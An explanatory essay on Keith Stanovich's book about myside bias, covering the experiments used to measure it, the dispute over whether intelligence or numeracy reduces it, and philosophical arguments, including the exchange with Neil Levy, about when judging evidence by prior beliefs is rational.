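# Keith Stanovich's The Bias That Divides Us: its claims and their reception

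## What is myside bias, and what does the book argue about it?

*The Bias That Divides Us* (2021) is a book by the psychologist Keith Stanovich about myside bias, the tendency to treat evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich argues that this bias, more than any general loss of respect for truth, explains why Americans on different political sides cannot agree on matters of fact. He also argues that intelligent people are as prone to it as anyone else. That would make it unusual, because intelligent people are less prone to most of the biases psychologists have studied.

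Stanovich, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, spent the first part of his career studying how people read, much of it with Richard West, whom he met in graduate school at the University of Michigan in the 1970s. Around 1990 the two turned to reasoning. Since then, Stanovich has mainly argued that rationality and intelligence are different. He defines rationality as having suitable goals, acting sensibly on them, and believing what the evidence supports, and he holds that intelligence tests do not measure this directly. His book on the subject, *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, won the Grawemeyer Award in Education in 2010.

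Stanovich previewed the argument about myside bias in a September 2020 essay for the online magazine Quillette, also titled "The Bias that Divides Us". MIT Press published the book in hardback in August 2021 and in paperback in March 2026. The paperback's table of contents lists the same six chapters and no new preface or afterword, and the page count is still 256, so the text appears to be unchanged.

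### Myside bias, confirmation bias and belief bias

In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview with the newsletter Beautiful Minds, Stanovich connects the book to a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wrote that of the fifty or so biases psychologists have discovered, forty-nine are "cute quirks" and one is "destroying civilization". Stanovich objects that the other forty-nine also do real damage, such as to people's finances and health, but he says the joke has truth in it and is the reason he wrote a book on the remaining one. Alexander called that bias confirmation bias, but Stanovich calls it myside bias and uses "confirmation bias" to mean something different.

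Stanovich says people show myside bias when they evaluate evidence, generate evidence or test hypotheses in a way that favours their own prior opinions and attitudes. He has used nearly the same definition for years, both in the essay and in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a research review he wrote with West and the psychologist Maggie Toplak. For example, someone who opposes nuclear power may find the flaw in a study that makes reactors look safe but miss the same flaw in a study that makes them look dangerous. She may think of six arguments against a new plant and one for it, or try to learn about reactor safety by reading only about accidents.

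In the book, Stanovich uses "confirmation bias" to mean testing a hypothesis by looking for evidence that would support it. A doctor who suspects that a certain food gives a patient headaches may reasonably ask about the days when the patient ate it. Klayman and Ha (1987) had already argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better understood as a "positive test strategy", a habit of checking the cases where one expects to find what one is looking for. The doctor may have no stake in the answer. She shows myside bias only if she has a favourite diagnosis and starts explaining away the days when the patient ate the food and felt fine. In *Is Myside Bias Irrational?* (2021), a review of the book, the philosopher Neil Levy describes Stanovich's distinction similarly, saying that looking for confirming evidence can be perfectly rational and that the trouble starts when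 a person no longer deals properly with opposing evidence.

Stanovich has not always separated myside bias from confirmation bias. In the 2013 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that one can view myside bias as a subclass of confirmation bias. The book's distinction affects the interpretation of older studies. If looking for supporting cases is often good practice, an experiment in which people do so is not by itself evidence that they favour their own side.

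Belief bias is the narrower tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. Stanovich, West and Toplak give an example from a standard test: all things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises. The test's instructions tell people at some length to assume the premises are true. People who still answer "does not follow" have let their knowledge of cigarettes interfere with a question about logic.

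The distinction between belief bias and myside bias is not perfectly sharp. In Quillette, Stanovich includes a finding about valid arguments among the forms of myside bias. Liberals find it easier than conservatives to see that an argument is valid when it ends in "therefore, marijuana should be legal", and the pattern reverses when the conclusion is that no one has the right to end the life of a fetus. This is a belief-bias task with a political opinion in place of a fact. It differs from the cigarette example because nearly everyone has the same belief about cigarettes, so that example doesn't divide people into sides.

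### How psychologists measure it

One way to detect myside bias is to show the same conduct to people from rival groups. The classic case is a football game that Dartmouth played at Princeton in November 1951, which left Princeton's star with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. Over the following days, the two student newspapers blamed each other's team. For *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril (1954) gave a questionnaire to psychology students a week after the game, 163 at Dartmouth and 161 at Princeton. Of the Princeton students, 86% said that Dartmouth had started the rough play, compared with 36% of the Dartmouth students. Most Dartmouth students blamed both teams. At Princeton, 93% called the game "rough and dirty", compared with 42% at Dartmouth, where another 39% wrote in "rough and fair".

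Those percentages are weak evidence about perception, because many of the students had only read about the game. Hastorf and Cantril got better evidence by showing the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students and having them mark every infraction they saw. The Princeton students marked an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while the Dartmouth students marked 4.3. (Retellings sometimes confuse the two steps. Ethos' *Book Review* (2023), in a journal for Singapore's civil servants, presents the questionnaire answers as reactions to the film.) A Dartmouth alumnus who watched a copy was so puzzled by the missing fouls that he sent a telegram asking for the part he assumed had been cut. Rauner Library's *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), a post by the Dartmouth library that holds the telegram, identifies him as Norris Williamson, who was about to show the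 film to other alumni in Denver. He later reported that "a good many experts" had watched it and found it a good game.

The numbers are less symmetrical than the story suggests. The two groups nearly agreed on the Princeton team's infractions, with averages of 4.2 and 4.4, so nearly all their disagreement was about Dartmouth's. The Dartmouth students even judged a larger share of their own team's infractions to be flagrant than of Princeton's. The referees had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which fits the Princeton students' count better than the Dartmouth students'. The film study shows that what people saw varied with their loyalties, but without a neutral count it cannot show whether both sides distorted what happened, or how much each did.

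Hastorf and Cantril drew the more radical conclusion that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe, only the different games that different people experienced. Stanovich's argument does not depend on that conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with his view that there are facts and people fail to converge on them.

Experimenters have more control when they ask people to rate arguments. In studies that Stanovich and West published in 2007 and 2008, participants graded the reasoning of students who had supposedly thought aloud about abortion. Experts had judged the arguments to be roughly equal in quality and strength. According to Stanovich, West and Toplak, both supporters and opponents of abortion rights gave better grades to the arguments on their own side, which the quality of the arguments cannot explain. Participants also preferred arguments that gave only one side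 to arguments that gave both, whichever side it was. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski and colleagues used a related method, in which people read about a flawed experiment and criticised it. They were harsher when its result went against their opinion.

A third design has people produce the arguments themselves. Toplak and Stanovich (2003) told participants that a year of university cost $12,000, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest, and asked for arguments both for and against making students pay the full cost. The instructions did not mention bias or ask anyone to set opinions aside. The measure is the number of arguments for one's own position minus the number against it, and on average people wrote more for their own. Of the designs, this one's results are probably the easiest to explain without assuming bias. A person may hold an opinion because she has heard more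 good arguments for it, in which case she is honestly reporting what she knows when she lists more arguments on that side.

### The dangerous-car experiment

All of these tasks involve opinions or loyalties that people know they have, so some participants may guess what the experimenter is testing. Stanovich and West tried to prevent this in an experiment that Stanovich, West and Toplak describe in detail. Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so nobody could notice the comparison between versions.

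One group of American students read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the department was considering banning its sale. The students rated on a six-point scale whether the United States should ban the car and whether it should be allowed on American streets like other cars. Another group read that Ford Explorers posed the same danger and that Germany was considering a ban, then answered the same questions about Germany and German streets. The researchers took the figure from the Ford Explorer's real crash statistics for the years shortly before the study and applied it to an imaginary German car.

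Of the students who read about the German car, 78.4% said that the United States should ban it, but only 51.4% of those who read about the Ford said that Germany should ban it. The gap was wider on the second question, where 73.7% would keep the German car off American streets and 39.2% would keep the Ford off German streets. The cars were equally dangerous, so the figures should have been roughly equal if the students had applied a consistent standard.

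The design has the advantage of resembling ordinary life, where people seldom see both versions of a case side by side. Its limit is that each student judged only one car, so no student contradicted herself and the bias shows up only as a difference between the groups. The scenarios also differ in more than the car's nationality. The Ford is named and the German car is not, so students may have drawn on what they already knew of a popular vehicle, perhaps from riding in one. They were also deciding what their own government should do in one case and what a foreign government should do in the other, and some may have been reluctant to tell Germans how to regulate their roads. Putting the same questions to German students would help to separate these explanations, because they should be harder on the Ford if loyalty is the cause.

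### The "myside society"

Stanovich uses findings like these to argue that we live in a "myside society," in which people on each side value truth, believe that their own side has it, and think that the other side has given up on facts. He rejects the view, common among commentators after 2016, that Western countries had entered a "post-truth" age in which people no longer cared about facts. His example in Quillette is from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early May 2020 protesters gathered at several state capitols to oppose stay-at-home orders, and Americans split along party lines over whether such crowds endangered public health. A few weeks later there were large demonstrations for other causes, and the two camps swapped positions. If people had stopped caring about evidence, one would expect them to ignore the health risk both times, but each camp invoked it when it counted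 against the other side.

The difference affects the choice of remedy, because telling people to respect the facts is pointless if they think they already do. But the thesis needs much more evidence than the experiments above. A gap in how two groups of students rated a car does not show that the same tendency keeps a country divided, or even that the tendency is a mistake.

Stanovich develops his argument over six chapters. In chapter 1 he surveys the experiments on myside bias. In chapter 2 he argues that the bias is often not irrational. People may properly use what they know to judge whether new evidence is credible, but they go wrong when they use a conviction, which is a belief that evidence cannot easily settle and that usually comes from values or group loyalty. In chapter 3 he calls myside bias an outlier because, he argues, it is unrelated to intelligence, unlike most other biases,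 and a person who shows a lot of it on one issue may show little on the next. He therefore looks for the explanation in the beliefs themselves, and in chapter 4 he treats convictions as memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind whether or not they are true. In chapter 5 he claims that "cognitive elites", the intelligent and highly educated, overlook this bias in themselves, above all the university psychologists who study their political opponents. In chapter 6 he proposes remedies, which range from treating one's beliefs less like possessions to opposing identity politics in universities.

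In CEI's *Best Books of 2021*, a reviewer for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends the book but suggests starting at chapter 4, having found the first three chapters dense with definitions and "hair-splitting distinctions." Skipping them may make the book more enjoyable, but readers need chapters 2 and 3 to judge its argument, because the political chapters depend on their claims about rationality and intelligence.

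## Are intelligent people less prone to it, and are some people biased on every issue?

Stanovich answers no to both questions. Psychologists can usually predict, at least roughly, who will fall for a bias, but he thinks they cannot predict who will show myside bias, so he calls it an "outlier bias."

Stanovich recalls in Quillette that when he and West began comparing people's biases in the 1990s, they noticed that people who showed one bias tended to show others, and that almost every bias was weaker in people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Many biases were also weaker in people inclined to actively open-minded thinking, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire about seeking and weighing evidence against one's own views. Stanovich and West expected myside bias to follow the same patterns. But Stanovich reports that it has no link with intelligence, education, actively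 open-minded thinking or a person's other biases, and that a person's myside bias on one issue doesn't predict their myside bias on another.

Even if intelligent people are no less biased, some people could still be consistently more biased than others on every issue. Stanovich also denies that they are, which is why he turns to memes for an explanation.

In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich says that myside bias is "totally uncorrelated with intelligence", which he considers unusual. Cognitive ability does correlate with other skills tested in the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which he built with West and Toplak. The correlations (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) are about .45 to .55 for probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning and avoiding belief bias. They are about .25 to .35 for avoiding framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded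 differently) and avoiding anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence one's estimate).

### The studies of students

For *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), Toplak and Stanovich had 112 undergraduates write arguments on three issues, including tuition fees and the sale of human organs. The more able students were no more balanced than the others, and a student's bias on one issue did not predict their bias on the other two. In the 1980s, David Perkins and colleagues had similarly found that more intelligent people produced more arguments overall, but that intelligence was much less strongly related to how many they produced against their own position.

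Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, instead asked 1,484 students about matters on which people's circumstances give them a reason to favour one side. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. Stanovich and West measured bias as the gap between the two groups and tested whether it narrowed among more able students. In eight such comparisons they found very little evidence that it did. Across this and related work, they found 15 positions on which students showed a myside bias, and the bias was not smaller in the more able half on any of them. The dangerous-car experiment had the same result.

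Some of these gaps may not be bias. One was between George W. Bush voters and John Kerry voters, over whether invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. Many people presumably voted for Bush because they already believed it had. To that extent, the gap reflects how people choose candidates, and one would not expect intelligence to shrink it.

The studies in which people judge arguments or experiments avoid this problem. Klaczynski and colleagues found that students with higher verbal ability were better at criticising flawed experiments, whether or not the result suited them. But their myside bias, measured as the difference between the two cases, was as large as everyone else's. In the experiments with arguments about abortion, which had over 1,200 participants, ability again made no difference to the bias, but the strength and content of a participant's opinion did. This fits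 Stanovich's view that the bias depends more on the belief than on the person.

### Why intelligence might help only when there is a warning

Belief bias seems closely related to myside bias, yet intelligent people are clearly better at avoiding belief bias. Stanovich attributes the difference to the instructions people get. People given the cigarette syllogism are told to take the premises as true. The hard part is doing so, because they have to keep what they know about cigarettes separate from the logic until they reach an answer. Stanovich calls this decoupling, and he thinks the capacity to sustain it is a key part of what tests of fluid intelligence measure. Someone grading an argument about abortion gets no such instruction, and her ability to set her opinion aside makes no difference if it never occurs to her to do so. Stanovich considers this second situation more lifelike, since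 hardly anyone outside a courtroom is told to ignore their opinions.

The explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in more than their instructions. There is no agreed way to grade a student's argument about abortion, as there is for a syllogism. A cleaner test would compare people doing the same myside task with and without the warning, to see whether the warning helps the more able ones more.

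The explanation also makes myside bias less of an outlier. If intelligence helps only when something alerts people to the problem, other biases should also be unrelated to intelligence when the test gives no such cue. Stanovich and West (2008) reported roughly this in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. In seven studies, they found no correlation between cognitive ability and a long list of biases, including myside bias, framing and anchoring. Stanovich now gives correlations of .25 to .35 for framing and anchoring. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the design of the tests, since only people who see both versions of a framing problem can notice that they ought to answer consistently.

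I think part of the contrast holds, because in the argument-writing and argument-rating tasks the same person deals with both sides, and ability still doesn't reduce the bias.

 

The claim about other biases is also less striking if those biases are only loosely connected to one another. Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that he does not expect the components of rational thinking to correlate as the parts of an intelligence test do, and that he regrets once having combined them into a single score.

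A more familiar worry is that nearly all the participants were university students. When everyone in a sample is fairly able, any effect of ability is harder to detect. Stanovich and his co-authors concede this but reply that several of the correlations were zero, not just low. Studies of the general population provide better evidence, and most of them were part of a dispute over whether ability makes the bias worse.

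### Are numerate people more partisan?

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, distinguish three views of human reasoning: that it helps people reach sound beliefs, that it is mostly powerless against intuition, and that it entrenches what people already think. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan is the best-known source of evidence for the third view.

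Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 people a small table of numbers to interpret. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a typical example. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the cities with gun control did better. Someone who compared only 223 with 107 would wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues varied which answer was correct, and they told some participants that the same numbers came from a skin cream trial.

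Numerate people did better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were the furthest apart. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, to defend their group's position. If so, Stanovich's claim is too weak, at least for politics, because ability would increase the bias rather than leave it unchanged.

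Other researchers have mostly failed to find that numeracy enlarges partisan bias. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that replicated the result, in Australia, six that did not, and three that had mixed results. One of the six failures is *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. The two groups were about equally accurate, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to enlarge.

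Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that the failures might be due to small samples that did not represent Americans properly. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a national panel recruited by random sampling, after checking with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. Their 2,355 participants each interpreted a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the gap was about 19 points in the less numerate half and about 2 in the more numerate half, the opposite of his original pattern, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

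Even if the original result is sound, its interpretation is disputed. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that this kind of experiment doesn't separate political loyalty from prior belief. A numerate conservative may have read a lot about gun control and concluded that it doesn't work. If she distrusts a table that shows the opposite, she may be relying on what she thinks she knows rather than protecting her group. To check this, Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants about their prior beliefs. Loyalty and prior belief both affected accuracy, and numeracy changed neither effect.

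This result counts against Kahan's theory and supports Stanovich's claim that ability does not alter the size of the bias. Stagnaro and colleagues also used a sample without the narrow range of ability found in a student body. Numeracy is related to intelligence, though, not identical to it. More numerate people did get the right answer more often, even when it was unwelcome. But as in Klaczynski's experiments, the more able did better with both welcome and unwelcome answers, and the gap between the two remained.

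Part of that gap may come from guessing. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for Islamic extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to guess in line with their politics when the arithmetic is hard, and many will accept an unwelcome answer when they can see the percentages.

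### Education and open-mindedness

The most awkward evidence about education comes from Toplak and Stanovich's own study of 112 students. Those who had spent more years at university showed less bias, even after the researchers controlled for age and cognitive ability. University may teach people to consider the other side, but students may also learn what an instructor wants when asked for arguments "for and against", or the more one-sided students may drop out. A separate comparison of freshmen and seniors found no significant difference in the overall bias score, although the seniors produced more arguments for the other side.

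So the evidence does not justify saying that education makes no difference. In *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), Stanovich and Toplak make the more cautious claim that even highly educated people show the bias, which could be true even if education reduced it. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than general schooling. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, students who knew more about the topic beforehand divided their attention more evenly between the two sides while reading and gave more balanced arguments afterwards.

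Actively open-minded thinking is the more puzzling case, because the questionnaire asks about almost exactly the habit that ought to prevent myside bias. *Metareasoning*, a journal editorial, describes the missing correlation as a paradox that Stanovich and Toplak themselves discuss at length: the questionnaire predicts performance on most tests of rational thinking, but not on this one. (Stanovich has since found faults in the questionnaire, but they concern a different problem.)

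Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, tested the relation in a new way. They had 274 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, judge whether 80 news headlines were true. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. The researchers could therefore measure how well people told true headlines from false ones separately from their myside bias, which was how much more readily they accepted headlines that favoured their own party, true or not. People who did well on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer were better at telling true from false (a correlation of .30), as were open-minded people (.28), but neither group was less biased. The open-minded were very slightly more biased, but that difference disappeared once the researchers took party into account. In a second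 study, 222 British and American adults judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Across the two studies, none of the 15 traits the researchers measured had a robust link with myside bias.

Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, is the strongest candidate for an exception. PsyPost's *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias* (2022) describes research in which humbler people were less inclined to prefer arguments for their own side or information from their own party. This held for Democrats and Republicans, and for people with strong convictions. But Hubeny and colleagues found no robust link between humility and myside bias, and in the three studies that Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson presented as a conference poster, *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (2025), humble and open-minded people showed more of the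 bias, though they also judged the arguments on their own side more accurately. Because studies have found effects in both directions, any general effect of these traits is probably small, and it may depend on how researchers measure the bias.

### Consistency across issues

Researchers have tested much less thoroughly whether some people are biased on every issue. The largest early studies cannot be used to test this because they measured bias as a difference between groups, so individual students have no scores to compare across issues.

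Toplak and Stanovich's 2003 study did give each student a score on each issue, but those scores may have been too unreliable to reveal a pattern. A student who writes five arguments for her side and three against gets a score of two, and thinking of one more argument would change it to one or three. Such measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. The expected observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. If, for example, the reliability was .3 on each issue and the true correlation between issues was .5, the expected observed correlation would be only .15. In a sample of 112, a correlation must reach about .19 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a fairly strong tendency to be biased on every issue.

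The worry applies beyond this study. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) reviewed the available tests and judged that measuring such differences was "still in its infancy".

Hubeny and colleagues' measure of bias on political headlines was more reliable, at .75. They also found that people's bias on half the headlines helped predict which false headlines they would believe in the other half, so bias seems somewhat consistent from one political story to the next. But all the stories engaged the same party loyalty, and different people took part in the vaccine study, so the researchers could not test whether someone who is biased about politics is also biased about vaccines.

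Two studies looked for a general tendency towards confirmation bias and got different results. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, used nine measures and found that biases in searching for, weighing and remembering information were too loosely related to indicate one underlying trait. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (2024) reports a common factor across nine tasks given to 200 participants. Its tasks were adapted from classic puzzles about testing a hypothesis, in which people have no opinion to defend. People who habitually look for confirming cases in such puzzles do not necessarily favour their own side in an argument about abortion.

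A good test would measure the same people's bias on several unrelated issues, with many questions on each, so that researchers could correct for unreliability in the measures. None of these recent studies did that. Stanovich's claim that people are not consistently biased from one issue to the next may well be right, but it has much weaker support than his claim about intelligence.

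## When is it irrational to judge evidence by what one already believes?

Stanovich thinks that judging evidence by what one already believes is irrational less often than the word "bias" suggests. He writes in Quillette that it is "shockingly hard" to show that myside bias is a thinking error for the individual, even if it damages public debate. By contrast, psychologists can easily construct situations in which framing and anchoring lead people into mistakes. If he is right, he needs a way to distinguish sensible uses of prior beliefs from those that keep people from agreeing on facts.

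### Why surprising evidence can discredit its source

People get most of their evidence from sources that may be wrong, and one way to judge a source is to compare its reports with what one already knows. If a bathroom scale shows that a woman has gained twenty kilos overnight, she should conclude that the scale is broken. Stanovich points out that scientists routinely reason like this. The further a result is from what they expected, the more they doubt its source and the less weight they give the result. He calls this knowledge projection, and he considers it rational for laypeople too, as long as the prior belief is real knowledge.

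The same habit can drive two reasonable people apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Ann and Ben consult two sources, and both think each is 80% likely to be reliable. Ann thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Source 1 then denies the claim and source 2 affirms it.

If the claim is true, source 1 would deny it only if it were unreliable and guessed wrong, which has a probability of 20% × 50%, or 10%. If the claim is false, source 1 would deny it if it were reliable (80%) or if it were unreliable and guessed right (10%), for a total of 90%. The denial is therefore nine times as likely if the claim is false, so it lowers Ann's odds from nine to one to even, or from 90% to 50%. Source 2's answer is equally strong evidence for the claim and returns her to 90%. Ben also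 ends where he began.

Their trust in the sources does not go back to where it was. Source 1 can be reliable only if the claim is false, and even then there is a one-in-nine chance that it was guessing. Ann thinks the claim is 10% likely to be false, so her trust in source 1 is 10% × 8/9, or about 9%. Ben's is 90% × 8/9, or 80%. Now source 1 affirms a new, unrelated claim that Ann and Ben had both considered 50% likely.

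| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first claim at the start | 90% | 10% |
| After source 1 denies it | 50% | 1% |
| After source 2 affirms it | 90% | 10% |
| Trust in source 1 | 9% | 80% |
| Trust in source 2 | 80% | 9% |
| Belief in the new claim after source 1 affirms it | 54% | 90% |

Ann and Ben now disagree about something they had agreed on, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Levy's review of the book adds to this argument an idea from the philosopher Endre Begby. People who have learned to expect bad evidence from a group, such as scientists or Democrats, are not surprised when the group produces more of it, and evidence they fully expected gives them no reason to change their minds.

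The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in an essay for Phenomenal World, defends another habit that looks like bias, searching harder for flaws in unwelcome studies. Suppose someone who doubts that corporate tax cuts help the economy reads one study that supports her view and one that contradicts it, and has time to check only one. If she finds a flaw, she knows what to make of the study, but if she finds none, she can't tell whether it is sound or she has missed something. She learns more from a successful search, so she should check the study she thinks is more likely to be flawed, which is the one that contradicts her. Dorst claims only that people's behaviour could be rational for this reason, not that it is. For this to be rational, she would also have to remember afterwards that she never checked the study that supports her, and people who check selectively in ordinary life probably don't.

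These arguments make many experiments on myside bias harder to interpret, because people with different prior beliefs should sometimes rate the same evidence differently. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019) respond to critics who raised this objection to their analysis of experiments on partisan bias. They answer that they chose the studies least open to the objection, and that most scientists and laypeople regard the results as bias. The choice of studies is the better defence, because most people calling something bias doesn't show that it is a mistake.

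Stanovich does think people are irrational to let their opinions affect their answers when an experimenter supplies the probabilities as numbers. Levy thinks this conclusion is hasty, because participants may distrust the numbers, like the numerate conservative with the gun control table, and answer according to what they think is true instead of what the data show. They would then be failing to do the task, but they would not be updating their beliefs improperly.

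### Knowledge and convictions

Ann's calculation gives the same result whether her 90% comes from years of reading or from a wish, so Stanovich looks at where the prior came from. In Quillette he imagines a psychology professor evaluating a new study on the heritability of intelligence, meaning the share of differences in intelligence between people that is due to genetic differences. The professor knows the evidence that heritability is substantial but would like it to be zero. He uses his prior properly if he judges the study by the expectation that heritability is above zero. Judging it by the belief that heritability is zero would be projecting something he wants to be true, which Stanovich calls irrational myside bias.

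Stanovich explains the difference with terms from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who compared beliefs to possessions in a 1986 paper. A testable belief is one that evidence can confirm or refute, and that a person holds because of evidence. Distal beliefs are those that neither experience nor scientific consensus can easily settle. Stanovich calls them convictions because people tend to be emotionally committed to them. In his view, people can rationally use testable beliefs, but not convictions, to judge new evidence.

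Stanovich's distinction conflates whether evidence could settle a belief with whether the person holds it because of evidence. The professor's case shows that the two can differ. Evidence can bear on whether heritability is zero, so the claim isn't distal in Abelson's sense. It counts as a conviction only because of why the professor would like to believe it. Conversely, someone may have thought for years about the moral status of animals and reached a view that no experiment could confirm. Levy rightly complains that Stanovich never clearly explains the distinction.

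For judging evidence, the more useful test is why someone holds the belief. By that test, we reach the right answer about the professor without condemning people for having values. But the professor is an easy case, because he knows what the evidence shows and knows that he dislikes it. Most partisans think the evidence supports them, and they would sincerely call their convictions testable beliefs.

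### "How do beliefs acquire people?"

Stanovich responds that people are usually wrong to think they reasoned their way to their convictions. He borrows a model that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt applied to morality, in which people get their views from inborn temperament and mostly unconscious social learning. As evidence, he cites findings that political ideology is considerably heritable, that liberals and conservatives differ on two of the five main personality traits, and that such differences appear early in life. Children also take in beliefs from parents, peers and schools before they can examine them.

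This is a good reason for people to be less sure that they chose their politics by argument, but it doesn't show that their politics are mistaken. A cautious temperament might make someone better at noticing certain dangers and worse at noticing others, and a child can learn true things from her parents without examining them. The origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it only if there is some reason to think that the process that produced it tends to produce errors.

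Stanovich uses memes to supply that reason. Because the amount of myside bias seems to vary more with the issue than with the person, he proposes to replace the question "How do people acquire beliefs?" with "How do beliefs acquire people?" He means that some ideas spread because they are easy to pick up and hard to give up, even if they are false or do their holders no good. In Beautiful Minds he gives the example of ideas that nobody could prove false. He suspects that if an idea has never passed a test of evidence or consistency, people may hold it only because it spreads well.

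He also thinks that ideas form groups, called memeplexes, whose members support one another. People easily accept a new idea that fits the group and tend to reject one that contradicts it. Stanovich compares the result to obesity. Humans evolved to like fat when it was scarce, but fatty food is now easy to get. Partisan media and social media algorithms similarly give people a constant supply of ideas they already like, and these combine into ideologies that turn ordinary factual beliefs into convictions.

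### Starting from 50%

Stanovich advises people to treat their beliefs less like possessions. As Levy reports it, a person who notices that a conviction is at stake should set her prior probability at 0.5 and evaluate the new evidence from there. If Ann and Ben had both done so, they would have ended at 50% on the first claim and trusted each source at about 44%. When source 1 affirmed the new claim, both would have moved to 72%, so their first disagreement would not have spread to it.

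Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, give a mathematical model in which 50% is also the point where the bias disappears. They measure an argument's strength by a likelihood ratio *x*, the probability of the argument if the belief is false divided by its probability if the belief is true. A ratio below 1 supports the belief. A biased person whose prior is *b* replaces *x* with

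*x′* = 2*x* · (1 − *b*)^γ / (*b*^γ + (1 − *b*)^γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the prior distorts the ratio. At *b* = 0.5 the two ratios are equal. With *b* = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, *x′* is half of *x*. An opposing argument with a ratio of 2 then has no effect on her at all, while a supporting argument with a ratio of 1/2 has the force of one with a ratio of 1/4.

Baccini and Hartmann argue that this can be rational under certain conditions, because the person learns not only the argument but also that her belief still fits her other beliefs in light of it. She can reasonably take that into account once, but she may have already used the fit with her other beliefs to arrive at 90%, in which case she is counting it twice.

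Their model also suggests that starting at 50% gives less protection than it seems to, because the order of the evidence affects the result. In ordinary Bayesian updating, as in Ann's case, order makes no difference. With γ = 0.5 in their model, a neutral person who hears an argument with a ratio of 1/2 and then one with a ratio of 2 finishes at about 55%, though the two should cancel. In the opposite order, she finishes at about 46%. The first argument shifts her belief, which then affects how she judges the second. To stay neutral, she would have to return to 50% before every argument, which would prevent her from ever learning anything.

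The rule also doesn't specify which claim a person should be neutral about. Gun control might reduce crime, increase it or make no difference, and she can't give all three a probability of 50%, because the total can't exceed 100%. Her choice of claim affects the answer. And she shouldn't use 50% if she has good evidence, as the professor does. The rule is best understood as advice for someone who suspects that her confidence comes mainly from loyalty and who has little evidence.

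### The exchange with Neil Levy

Levy's 2021 review started an exchange with Stanovich in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal. Levy accepts much of the book, including its argument that myside reasoning is often rational. He objects that Stanovich has not shown that such reasoning is irrational when convictions are involved.

Levy first doubts that anyone's priors come purely from evidence. A person may have revised her beliefs many times in light of evidence, but she had to start with some beliefs, and those came from her biology and upbringing. If such origins disqualify a conviction, they seem to disqualify every other belief too. Levy suggests Stanovich could answer that people with very different priors reach roughly the same beliefs when they have enough good evidence. On this view, the starting point doesn't matter much for testable beliefs, whereas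 convictions may never respond to evidence.

This answer is sound if people can still find sources they trust. If two more sources that Ben trusted at 80% had each affirmed the first claim, his belief in it would have risen from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. But if Ann and Ben hear only from the two sources they already disagree about, more reports may not bring their views closer. The regress objection therefore changes the distinction but doesn't destroy it. What matters is whether a belief would respond to good evidence, not whether it originally came from evidence.

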